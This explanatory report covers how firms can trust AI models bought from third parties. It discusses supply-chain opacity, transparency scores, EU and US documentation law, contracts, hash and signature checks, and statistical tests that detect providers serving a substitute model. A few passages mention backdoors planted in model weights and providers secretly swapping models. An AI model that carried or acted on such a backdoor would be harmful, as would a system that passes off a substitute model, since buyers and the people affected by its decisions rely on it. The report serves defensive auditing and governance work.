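# Trusting Third-Party AI Models When Training Data and Methods Are Unknown

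## Who knows what when data, training and use are split between firms

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To tell good loans from bad ones, a programmer collects past loans and runs a procedure on them, called training, instead of writing the rules herself. Training produces a model, a program that takes in a new loan application and outputs a prediction. In the early years of the field, one organisation, and often one researcher, did all of this. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work is now split between firms. Some collect and label data, others train models on it, others adapt those models to a profession such as medicine, and another firm uses the result.

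When separate organisations collect the data, develop the model and use it, each sees only part of the process. Most of the literature calls this arrangement an "AI supply chain", though "industrial compartmentalisation" is more descriptive. The supplier is the organisation that provides the model, whether it trained the model itself or adapted someone else's. The buyer is the organisation that uses the model, even if it downloaded the model free of charge. Buyers usually receive a finished model, or access to one over the internet, with little information about how it was made.

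*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on governing machine learning, sorts the parties into roles. A data collector finds the examples. A model builder picks a training method and produces the model. A model owner has a task for it, sets the requirements and decides who may use the model. An end user, such as a company's customer or a hospital's patient, deals with the finished system. A firm can hold several roles or share a role with other firms.

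In an invented example, a mid-sized lender buys a model from a vendor to sort loan applications into those it can approve at once, those it should refuse and those a member of staff should read. The vendor made the model by taking a general-purpose language model that a third firm, the developer, had published for download, and training it further on old loan applications. The lender is the model owner and the buyer, and the vendor is its supplier. The builder's role is split between the vendor and the developer, with which the lender has no contract. The applicants may never learn that the lender used a model to sort their applications.

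### Training, weights and kinds of access

Inside a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which determine what it does. Training sets them. The builder runs a small random batch of examples through the model and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers; this measure is the loss. Then the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

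new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the size of the step. The program repeats the step until the loss stops falling by much. The trained model runs without the examples, so one firm can give a model to another without handing over the data. Each example has shifted many of the weights slightly, but these shifts are added to those from all the other examples, and nobody can recover the list of examples from the weights.

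The builder measures the model's performance on examples kept out of training. The lender can rely on that measurement only to the extent that those examples resemble its own applicants.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It uses the same step as above, but starts from weights that someone else has set. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as fine-tuning. A complete account of the developer's original training would therefore still leave out much of what shaped the model that the lender receives.

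An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. A hosted model runs on someone else's computers, and the customer normally has black-box access, meaning that it sees only the inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and inner workings. The vendor in the example sells its model hosted and, for a higher fee, will install a copy on the lender's own machines, but it doesn't provide the training data in either case.

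### What each hand-over passes on and loses

The collectors of the developer's data copied web pages, licensed some archives and paid people to write and label further examples. They gave the developer the files but little information about who wrote the pages and on what terms, what instructions the labellers followed, or which sources proved unusable. The developer then removed duplicates and whatever its filters marked as junk. Unless someone kept a log, the reasons for those choices were lost too.

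When the developer published the model, the vendor got the weights, code to run them, a licence and a short document describing the model. The vendor can inspect every number in the model but cannot tell from them whether the developer's data included ten years of forum posts about how to get a loan application past a bank.

The vendor fine-tuned the model on applications from three other lenders, each marked as repaid or defaulted. One lender counted a loan as defaulted after a single missed payment, and another only after three. The vendor's staff knew this at the time and chose a rule for reconciling the records. The vendor passes none of this on to the lender using the model, which receives a connection, a manual and an accuracy figure. That lender may not even learn which base model the vendor started from. The applicant receives a decision and perhaps a sentence of reasons.

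Information is also lost on the way up the chain. The developer does not know that its model sorts loan applications, and the vendor does not see how this lender's applicants differ from the ones in its records. IBM and Writer, which sell models to other businesses, have both disclosed that they lack key information about how their customers use the models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores how much large developers make public. Neumann and Singh (2026) write more generally in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages, so usually nobody observes them all.

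Knowledge about data can be lost between teams as well as between companies. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. In most of these organisations, the team that built the model was not the team that collected, owned and understood the data. Written descriptions of the data were almost never sufficient, and people kept the missing details in their heads. One interviewee worked from a shared database in which a single row could have 10,000 fields, because other teams kept adding fields and nobody tracked them. Another was given a 50-row spreadsheet to build a model from. A third gave the same specification to several labelling companies and got back widely differing labels. Only two members of model teams mentioned any fairness requirement, though a lender could hardly do without one.

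The interviews are at least five years old and predate the boom in general-purpose models. They mostly reflect the model builders' view, because the sample included few managers and no dedicated data specialists. Still, if colleagues in the same company cannot find out what a data column means, a buyer separated from the data by two contracts is unlikely to find out.

### Why firms split the work

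Firms divide the work mainly because of money. Gathering, labelling and cleaning thousands or millions of examples is expensive, and Hopkins and colleagues find the first signs of division in free public datasets and then in paid labelling services. Training was divided next, as researchers learned to adapt existing models to new tasks at a fraction of the cost of starting afresh. From 2022, general-purpose models made this the normal route for businesses. IBM gave Wan and colleagues a rare breakdown of the cost of starting afresh. Its Granite 3 8B, a small model by the standards of large developers, cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on preparing data. A mid-sized lender will not spend that much to sort applications, and it would struggle to hire the people, whereas a developer can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division as a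 sign of a maturing industry, and they are surely right about cost and skill.

Chip making divided in a similar way decades ago. Many companies that sell processors only design them and send the designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies, because a modern factory costs billions and few designers could keep one busy. The model trade has similar economics, but the buyer of a model is less able to check what it receives. A chip designer knows what the circuit should do with each input and can check the finished chips against the design. The lender has no such design, because the model was trained so that nobody would have to write down the right output for every possible loan application.

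### How much suppliers withhold

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models, using 100 questions and giving one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. They include what the five largest sources of licensed data are and whether any third party has direct access to the training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with an AI agent as a second searcher. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then object.

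The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before (reported as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the Stanford CRFM's 2025 web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). IBM scored 95, the highest since the Index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop from 58 overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers rewrote the questions. Of the 100 questions, 55 are new, only 9 are unchanged, and several are stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of companies willing to fill in a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. One company that declined replied that such transparency was not appropriate for a company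 selling to enterprises.

Companies scored lowest on training data. They averaged 15 per cent on the five questions about the data's properties (size, languages, subject matter, outside access, and whether others could rebuild it), and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 31 per cent on how they acquired the data. Only IBM described its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and only IBM lets outsiders such as auditors see it. Six companies did not disclose which earlier models their own model depends on.

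Publishing the weights does not settle any of this. Five of the 13 flagships were open-weight models, the kind from which the lender's vendor started, and their developers are far apart:

| Developer | Total score (of 100) | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% |
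| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% |

The Index's site still lists the December 2025 edition as current, so these figures describe the flagships of mid-2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has similar findings. It covers 16 notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. The report does mention one exception, a model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. That model, Apertus 70B, also has the highest documentation score in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, with 38 points out of 42.

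The average in *MÖVE*, over 39 models from 13 providers, is 26.9 points. This can't be compared with the Index's average, even though it looks better, because the 21 questions in *MÖVE* are different and come from the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act. The lowest score, 18, belongs to Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, one firm's fine-tuned version of another firm's model. This is only one example, but it matches the lender's situation.

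Suppliers increasingly make their disclosures in private, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). A paying customer may therefore get more information than the public scores suggest, either through a contract or because a law requires the supplier to disclose it.

### Reasons for keeping details back

Copyright is the most obvious reason for developers to keep their training data secret. Listing sources shows rights holders what they could sue over, and Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one such case. Competition is another reason, because companies that have spent fortunes on data and computing power see both as their advantage over rivals. Publishing known risks can also help a customer who later sues the developer.

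Withholding information can also protect people outside the firm. Training data may contain personal records, and the vendor in the example could not simply pass on three lenders' files about their borrowers. The model can also reveal such data, since models sometimes memorise items like credit card numbers from their training data, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues note. Detailed disclosure can also help attackers. Neumann and Singh give the example of the hidden safety instructions that a supplier adds to a model. Anyone who can read these instructions can tailor an attack to them.

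Wan and colleagues conclude that companies mostly choose how much to disclose, rather than being bound by these reasons. IBM earned all 34 points on data, computing power and the other ingredients. Midjourney, which is also American and subject to the same copyright law, earned none, and neither did Mistral in France. Wan and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to answer some questions, yet both describe how they guard their weights against theft. A buyer therefore has reason to treat a refusal as a decision that a supplier might reverse for an important enough customer. The four business-focused companies in the Index earned on average about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models.

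Sometimes, though, a supplier cannot disclose information, even if it is willing to. A firm that trained its model in a rented data centre may not know how much energy the training used, and a contract may forbid it to share what it does know. Similarly, the vendor in the example cannot describe the developer's data.

### Why an upstream choice can surface anywhere

Buyers of ordinary software also depend on parts they did not write, but those parts are modular. A part that calculates interest has a stated job, and an engineer can test it alone and, if it fails, replace it without changing the rest. Models largely lack this modularity. When the vendor fine-tuned the developer's model, it adjusted weights that the developer's data had already set, so the result has no separate loan-sorting part on top of an untouched language part.

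Hopkins and colleagues compare the outcome to a blended soup. In their formal version, two different histories of data and training steps can produce models that behave identically, so nobody can tell from the finished model which history it had. The lender also has no fixed place in the model to look for the effects of an early decision, such as leaving out most Polish text or keeping a batch of badly labelled examples. The decision might make the model worse at reading letters from Polish applicants, or affect it in some way that nobody thought to check. The same is true of deliberate tampering, such as a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has put into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present.

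Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause problems together. Suppose the vendor tests its model on a public set of loan records that the developer had collected as training data years before. The vendor's accuracy figure then partly measures how well the model remembers those records, and the vendor has no way of knowing this. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

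Hopkins and colleagues studied base models whose training had made their outputs independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex, and found that models fine-tuned from them did not reliably keep this property. A downstream firm could undo the base model's constraint, but would then do worse on its other aims. The constraint also changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even when the downstream firm defined fairness differently. The lender therefore learns little about the vendor's version from the developer's statement that its model treats men and women alike.

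The lender also has to explain its decisions. Suppose it combines the vendor's score with a credit bureau's score in its own decision rule, and a refused applicant asks why. A common method estimates how much a small change in each input would change the result. If the lender had access to every model in the chain, it could measure this directly. Without that access, it must multiply its own estimate by those its suppliers send. Each estimate contains some error, and Hopkins and colleagues prove a bound on the total error that can grow exponentially with the number of links. In their simulations, which used small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations differed more from the direct ones as the chain got longer and wider. People who followed the combined explanations would have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. The size of the effect in a real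 lending system is unknown.

Responsibility is dispersed in the same way. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list this among the sources of harm that supply chains have added to AI. They note that the lack of any overall design has let the stronger parties assume they owe very little. If the lender's model rejects creditworthy applicants, the developer can say it never offered a model for credit decisions, and the vendor can say it only adjusted what the developer had published. The applicants, who have heard of neither company, will complain to the lender.

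## Getting documents from the supplier

The lender's cheapest check is to ask the supplier for its documentation. Suppliers commonly document their models in model cards, datasheets, system cards and AI bills of materials.

A model card describes one model, usually in a few pages. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, wanted it to cover who made the model, which uses the maker intends and rules out, what data it was trained and tested on, how accurate it is for different groups of people, and where it tends to fail. The lender should look first at the accuracy for different groups, because a model that sorts 93 per cent of all applications correctly could still be wrong about a third of the self-employed applicants.

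A datasheet describes a dataset by answering a list of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Whoever assembled the data explains, for example, why they collected it, what each record represents, who labelled it and what they threw out. A datasheet for the vendor's loan records would have to state what counted as a default, which is the detail that never reached the lender.

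A system card covers the model together with the hidden instructions, filters and tools the supplier put around it. Large developers publish one with most of their flagship models. These cards mostly describe tests run before release and contain little about training data.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, including the base model and its version, the datasets, the software packages and the licences. It is most useful when one of those components turns out to be bad. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and many later image generators on the dataset, and nobody could list all the affected models. A search would have found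 them if every model had come with a complete bill of materials.

Software can compile part of this inventory. Cesarano and Monperrus did so for 48 open-source projects that firms use to build and run AI systems, and found that these depend on 11,508 further packages. A scanner finds such packages by reading the program files, but it cannot identify the datasets from the weights, so the supplier has to enter those by hand.

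### How complete the documents are

Gupta and Galinkin noted in *Green Lighting ML* (2020) that many people cited model cards and datasheets but few wrote them. They suspected that the documents took too much manual work, followed no common standard and brought their writers little benefit, particularly since nobody enforced them. They proposed having engineers' existing tools run the checks and show the result as a simple badge.

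Writing a card has become easier since then. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, supplies a template, and many uploaders use it. Stanford researchers led by Weixin Liang analysed 32,111 model cards from the site in a study published in 2024. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did accounted for most of the downloads. Uploaders filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The lender most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because they would describe where the model fails and the evidence for it.

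Those figures are more than two years old and cover a site where students and hobbyists upload models as well as large companies. The large companies document their models better, but the Transparency Index found their disclosures weakest on training data.

### What EU law compels

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to write documents of this sort. If the lender, the vendor and the developer all do business in the EU, the developer has four duties under *Article 53* of the Act. It must keep full technical documentation of the model and give it to the authorities on request. It must give a shorter set of documents to firms that build the model into their own systems, as the vendor does. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

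The shorter set must contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Most of these are practical: the tasks the developer intends the model for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the licence, the model's size and architecture, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. One item covers the type and provenance of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer curated it. The full documentation also includes how much data there was, how the developer obtained and selected it, how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and biases, and why the developer designed the training as it did. The developer must record these extra details but need not show them to the vendor.

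The vendor can argue for getting more than the listed items. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the documents must also give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. But the same provision protects trade secrets and intellectual property, which the developer can cite as a reason to refuse.

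Anyone can read the summary of training content. Developers fill in a template that the Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. They name the large public datasets they used, state whether they also used licensed data, customers' data or synthetic data, and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken. A forum full of advice on getting a loan application past a bank might be too small to be listed. Even if it is listed, the lender won't know how many of the forum's pages remained after the developer filtered the data.

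A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from the first two duties but still has to publish the summary. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. The lender's vendor started from a downloaded model, so it may have no right to the Annex XII documents. If the vendor had rented a closed model instead, it would have the documents but not the weights.

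The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, gives developers a standard form for their documentation. Developers that sign it also agree to answer further requests from downstream firms, normally within 14 days. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the form largely keeps the Act's division between what authorities see and what downstream firms see. A vendor whose developer has signed therefore gets much the same information, but better organized. A developer that hasn't signed must show that it complies in some other way, and has wide discretion over what it passes on.

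### Written agreements between firms

The Act leaves the remaining gaps to contracts. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring people or assessing their credit. Under Article 25(4), the firm that provides such a system and the firms that supply its parts must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this article in July 2026. It names AI models among the parts that an agreement must cover and adds breaches to the list of offences that carry a fine.

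Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this requires the developer of an open general-purpose model to have a written agreement with the vendor, even when it doesn't owe the vendor Annex XII documents. A developer seems unlikely to sign one with everyone who downloads its weights. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which may explain what it expects. The AI Office is also supposed to recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues reported that it had not yet published any.

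Article 25(2) covers a buyer that turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If the lender bought a tool for sorting customers' emails and used it to grade loan applications, it would take on the legal duties of a provider. The original supplier would then have to give the lender technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and let it run tests. The supplier does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale may be enough, so the lender should look for one before it buys.

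### Dates and enforcement

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025 (EUbusiness), but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

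The rules for high-risk systems, including the one on written agreements, were also due to start in August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Until then, a vendor that wants a written agreement from a developer has to negotiate for one.

| Document | Who receives it | Applies from | Who enforces |
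|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Annex XII documents | Firms building the model into their systems | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Summary of training content | The public | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Written agreement under Article 25(4) | The high-risk system's provider and its suppliers | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
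| Instructions for using a high-risk system | The organisation using it | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |

The lender can read the public summary today, and from December 2027 the vendor will have to give it instructions for use, unless the vendor first sold the system before then. In that case, the high-risk rules will apply only if the system's design changes significantly. The vendor will presumably retrain its model periodically on new loan records, and whether the lender ever gets the instructions could depend on whether that retraining counts as a significant change.

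A vendor that gets nothing from the developer can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the vendor to identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. The lender can't use this channel because it only uses the vendor's system and has built nothing on the model.

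### Disclosure rules in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a description of their training data online if the public in California can use the system. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, a rough count of the data points, and the period in which they collected the data. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. The law covers systems released since 2022, including those under open licences, and also applies to firms that substantially modify a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. But it requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers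 to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

This law probably doesn't cover the vendor's loan sorter, because the vendor sells it to businesses and it produces a sorting decision. The law probably does cover the developer's general-purpose model, so the lender could look up the developer's page if the vendor has told the lender which model it started from.

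The federal government asks for documents when it buys AI models. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies that buy large language models to obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would limit contractors to American AI systems. To comply, a vendor would need to know which model its product was built from, because the product might be a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese open-weight model. These terms don't apply to private sales, but a supplier that has already written the cards for a federal agency has little reason to refuse them to a lender.

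### What a firm needs for its own compliance

Punzi and colleagues studied what happens when a firm tries to comply with the AI Act using someone else's model. Academic researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to plan a recruitment system in which a third-party language model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match and draws up a shortlist. Staff make the final choice. The researchers broke the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 items and wrote 488 questions that the system's provider should be able to answer.

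The scoring step has one question for each of seven provisions. It lists the evidence a provider could gather for any model and the further evidence it might have for an open one.

| What the provider has to establish | Evidence available in any case | Further evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Risks such as discrimination (Article 9) | Comparisons of scores between groups; test prompts with varied applicants | Results on benchmark datasets |
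| Which details of a CV it assumes predict good work (Article 10) | Prompt templates; tests that remove one detail at a time; experts' views | Analysis of how much each detail matters to the model |
| What the score measures and how the system computes it (Annex IV) | The developer's model card; reasons for the chosen measures | The scoring algorithm |
| Warning signs in the outputs (Article 12) | Logs; bias-detection tools; automatic alerts | Periodic benchmark tests |
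| Limits of the data, for the user's instructions (Article 13) | Description of expected inputs and of test data; the model card | Description of how the data was preprocessed |
| How staff can interpret a score (Article 14) | Explanations based on the outputs | Explanations based on the model's internal representation of the text |
| Errors caused by a third party's system (Article 15) | Version control; fallback arrangements; monitoring | Reports of tests that detect decline after a model change |

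The line between the last two columns is debatable in places. A firm can also benchmark a hosted model, so the entries for Articles 9 and 12 understate what it can do with a closed one. The gap is more serious for Annex IV, which requires the provider to explain how the system arrives at a score, including the third-party model's role. If that model is closed, the provider's main evidence about its role is a model card that the third party wrote.

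The provider could close much of this gap if it had the specification of the training process, the methods used and the reasons for the main design choices. The developer records these in the full documentation it keeps for the authorities. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider remains legally responsible for showing that its system conforms, whether or not it sees that documentation. Users then depend on what the provider knows. A rejected job applicant may ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer can pass on only what it has learned.

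The researchers have yet to test their questions on a working recruitment system, so nobody knows how often missing information would make a real assessment fail. The lender's vendor has a harder task than the bank in one respect. The bank planned to use the model as it came, so the study's questions on data sources are about test data. The vendor trained its model further, so it must also answer for the quality of the loan records.

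### Should suppliers have to disclose more?

The best argument for the present limits is that a popular model may have thousands of downstream firms, some of them competitors of the developer, and a training method disclosed to all of them would no longer be secret. There are far fewer authorities, and they need the details to supervise. Punzi and colleagues, who want more disclosure, accept that restrictions to protect trade secrets may be proportionate. Paperwork also costs money, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because compliance was a heavier burden than it had expected. A mid-sized lender also might not know how to use a specification of someone else's training run.

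The Act requires the vendor to prove compliance, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence. Unless its model is exempt, the developer has already written fuller documentation than it shares, so sharing more would take little extra work. A small vendor may not be able to get these documents through a contract, because the developer has many other customers and can refuse to negotiate.

A competitor would most like to copy the exact data mixture and the order of training steps, but these details would help the vendor least. The vendor would learn more from knowing that the developer's filters removed most Polish text, or that the developer checked for bias by sex but not by age, and a competitor would gain little from either fact. A rule requiring developers to share the results of their data checks with downstream firms in confidence would meet most of those firms' need while keeping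 the data mixture and training steps secret. The Act does not contain such a rule, but a vendor could ask for the same terms in a written agreement.

### The lender's request

The lender will do better with specific questions than with a request for "all documentation". Before signing, it can send the vendor a list of questions and ask for one of four replies to each: the answer itself, "we know but won't tell you", "we don't know", or "nobody recorded it". A blank in a model card could mean any of the last three.

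The vendor can tell the lender from its own files which base model and version it started from, which years and kinds of borrower the loan records cover, how it reconciled the three lenders' definitions of default, and whether it kept its test records separate from its training records. If the records contain the necessary details, it can also calculate its accuracy separately for the self-employed, older applicants or people with short credit histories. The vendor may refuse to share some of this information, but it can't claim not to have it. The information is probably more useful to the lender than anything the developer could supply, because it concerns the data closest to the lender's own decisions.

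Only the developer can establish whether the public loan records that the vendor used as a test were also in the original training data, and only it knows which languages and websites its filters cut back, what instructions it gave its labellers, and whether it trained the model on another model's outputs. The vendor can forward these questions. If the developer released the model under an open licence, it may have no duty to reply, and the lender will have to make do with the public summary and any model card that came with the download.

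There may be some questions that nobody can answer. The developer copied web pages without learning who wrote them or why, so it can't tell whether somebody planted false information in them. If a labelling contractor didn't record why its staff settled doubtful cases as they did, those reasons are lost. And nobody can list which of the millions of training examples led the model to refuse a particular applicant.

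The lender can make some of the vendor's answers enforceable by writing them into the contract. It can attach the replies, have the vendor warrant that they are accurate, and reserve the right to show them to a regulator. It should also require notice before the vendor changes the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months, while customers had no published list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. The lender can start from two sets of sample terms from 2023 that Punzi and colleagues mention, one that lawyers drafted with the Commission's support for public bodies buying AI, and one from the Society for Computers and Law.

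A warranty gives the lender someone to sue if a reply proves false, provided that the lender finds out and the vendor is still solvent, but it doesn't help the lender find out. Suppose the vendor writes in its datasheet that all three lenders' records went through the same rule for defaults. It would write the same sentence if it had applied the rule, if it had meant to but a programmer had skipped one file, or if it were lying. A digital signature or a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) can show that nobody altered the datasheet or the weights after the vendor released them. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching hash doesn't show whether the vendor produced the model in the way its paperwork describes. The lender can't tell this from the datasheet alone, though an independent auditor with access to the vendor's records might be able to.

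## Checking that the model is the one named

Suppose the vendor says that it built the loan sorter on version 3.1 of the developer's model, and that the lender will be using release 2.4 of the sorter. Either statement could be wrong. The vendor may have downloaded a tampered copy of the model, or it may replace release 2.4 with something cheaper a month after the lender signs. A firm that has the file can check it against the publisher's original almost perfectly, but one that only sends inputs to someone else's computer has to rely on statistical tests of the outputs.

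### A downloaded file

The developer hashes the model's weights by running the file through a public procedure, commonly SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The developer publishes the code, and the vendor runs the same procedure on its download. If the codes match, the vendor has exactly the file that the developer hashed.

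However, an intruder who can replace the file on a download site can often replace the code printed beside it. A digital signature makes this harder:

1. The developer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. It hashes the weights and computes a signature from the hash and the private key.
3. The vendor hashes its own download and uses the public key to check that the signature fits that hash.

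Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so the intruder would have to steal that key as well. The vendor should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder could also put a false key there.

Neither check detects changes made before the developer signed the file. If an employee had already planted a backdoor, the developer would have signed the altered file unknowingly, and every later check would pass.

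Legitimate changes to the weights alter the hash too. Once the vendor fine-tunes the model, the lender can't use the developer's hash to confirm which base model the sorter came from, and would need a test of shared ancestry instead. But the vendor can hash and sign its own release 2.4, and the lender can write that hash into the contract. If the lender pays for a copy on its own machines, it can recompute the hash at any time.

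### A hosted model

With a hosted model, the lender has no file to hash. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define the problem formally. The provider names a model, M_spec, but may serve another, M_alt, which could be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or an unrelated model. The named model gives output y to input x with probability P_spec(y | x), and the service gives it with probability P_actual(y | x). The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

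H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every input x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some input x

Providers usually substitute models to save money. One way is to compress, or quantise, the model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or more, so that it needs less memory and its answers change only slightly. A provider may also divert requests to another model when it is busy.

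An auditor has to compare many answers at once, because a language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between various services and their own copies of two open models over 100 prompts, which they attributed to differences in hardware and software.

### How the equality test works

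Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the named model. If both run the same model, an answer from the service should resemble a reference answer about as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

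MMD = (average k within the reference answers) + (average k within the service's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

For example, suppose the reference model and the service each answer one prompt three times, and each word counts as a token. The reference model answers "refer to staff" twice and "refer to manager" once. The service answers "send to staff" twice and "send to manager" once. The three pairs of reference answers match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 7/3, and the service's answers have the same average. The nine pairs that take one answer from each side have 14 matches, an average of 14/9. So MMD = 7/3 + 7/3 − 28/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56.

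To find out whether 1.56 is large, the auditor pools the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in each of the 20 possible ways, and recalculates the statistic each time. Two divisions, the real one and the same one with the groups swapped, give 1.56, and none of the others gives more than 0.44. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one, which is 2/20, or 0.1.

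Before starting, the auditor sets a threshold for the p-value, commonly 0.05, and rejects H₀ only if the result is lower. Here the auditor can't reject H₀, even though the two sides' answers had no first word in common. With four answers on each side and still no first word in common, there would be 70 divisions and the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03, which is low enough. Real audits use hundreds of answers and try a random selection of divisions.

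The test gives a false positive when it flags an honest provider and a false negative when it misses a substitution. The threshold limits false positives, here to 5 per cent of tests. The false negative rate depends on how much the substitute differs from the named model and how many answers the auditor collects. A test's power is the share of substitutions it catches.

### Audits of open models

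Gao and colleagues first tried the test on substitutions they had made themselves. The test used an average of ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia extracts, and had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed copies and copies that put a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of those between closely related models such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

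"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests run in summer 2024 on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. The tests flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and the commonly used 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 were flagged. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test; the paper discloses the connection. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a mid-sized lender could afford one.

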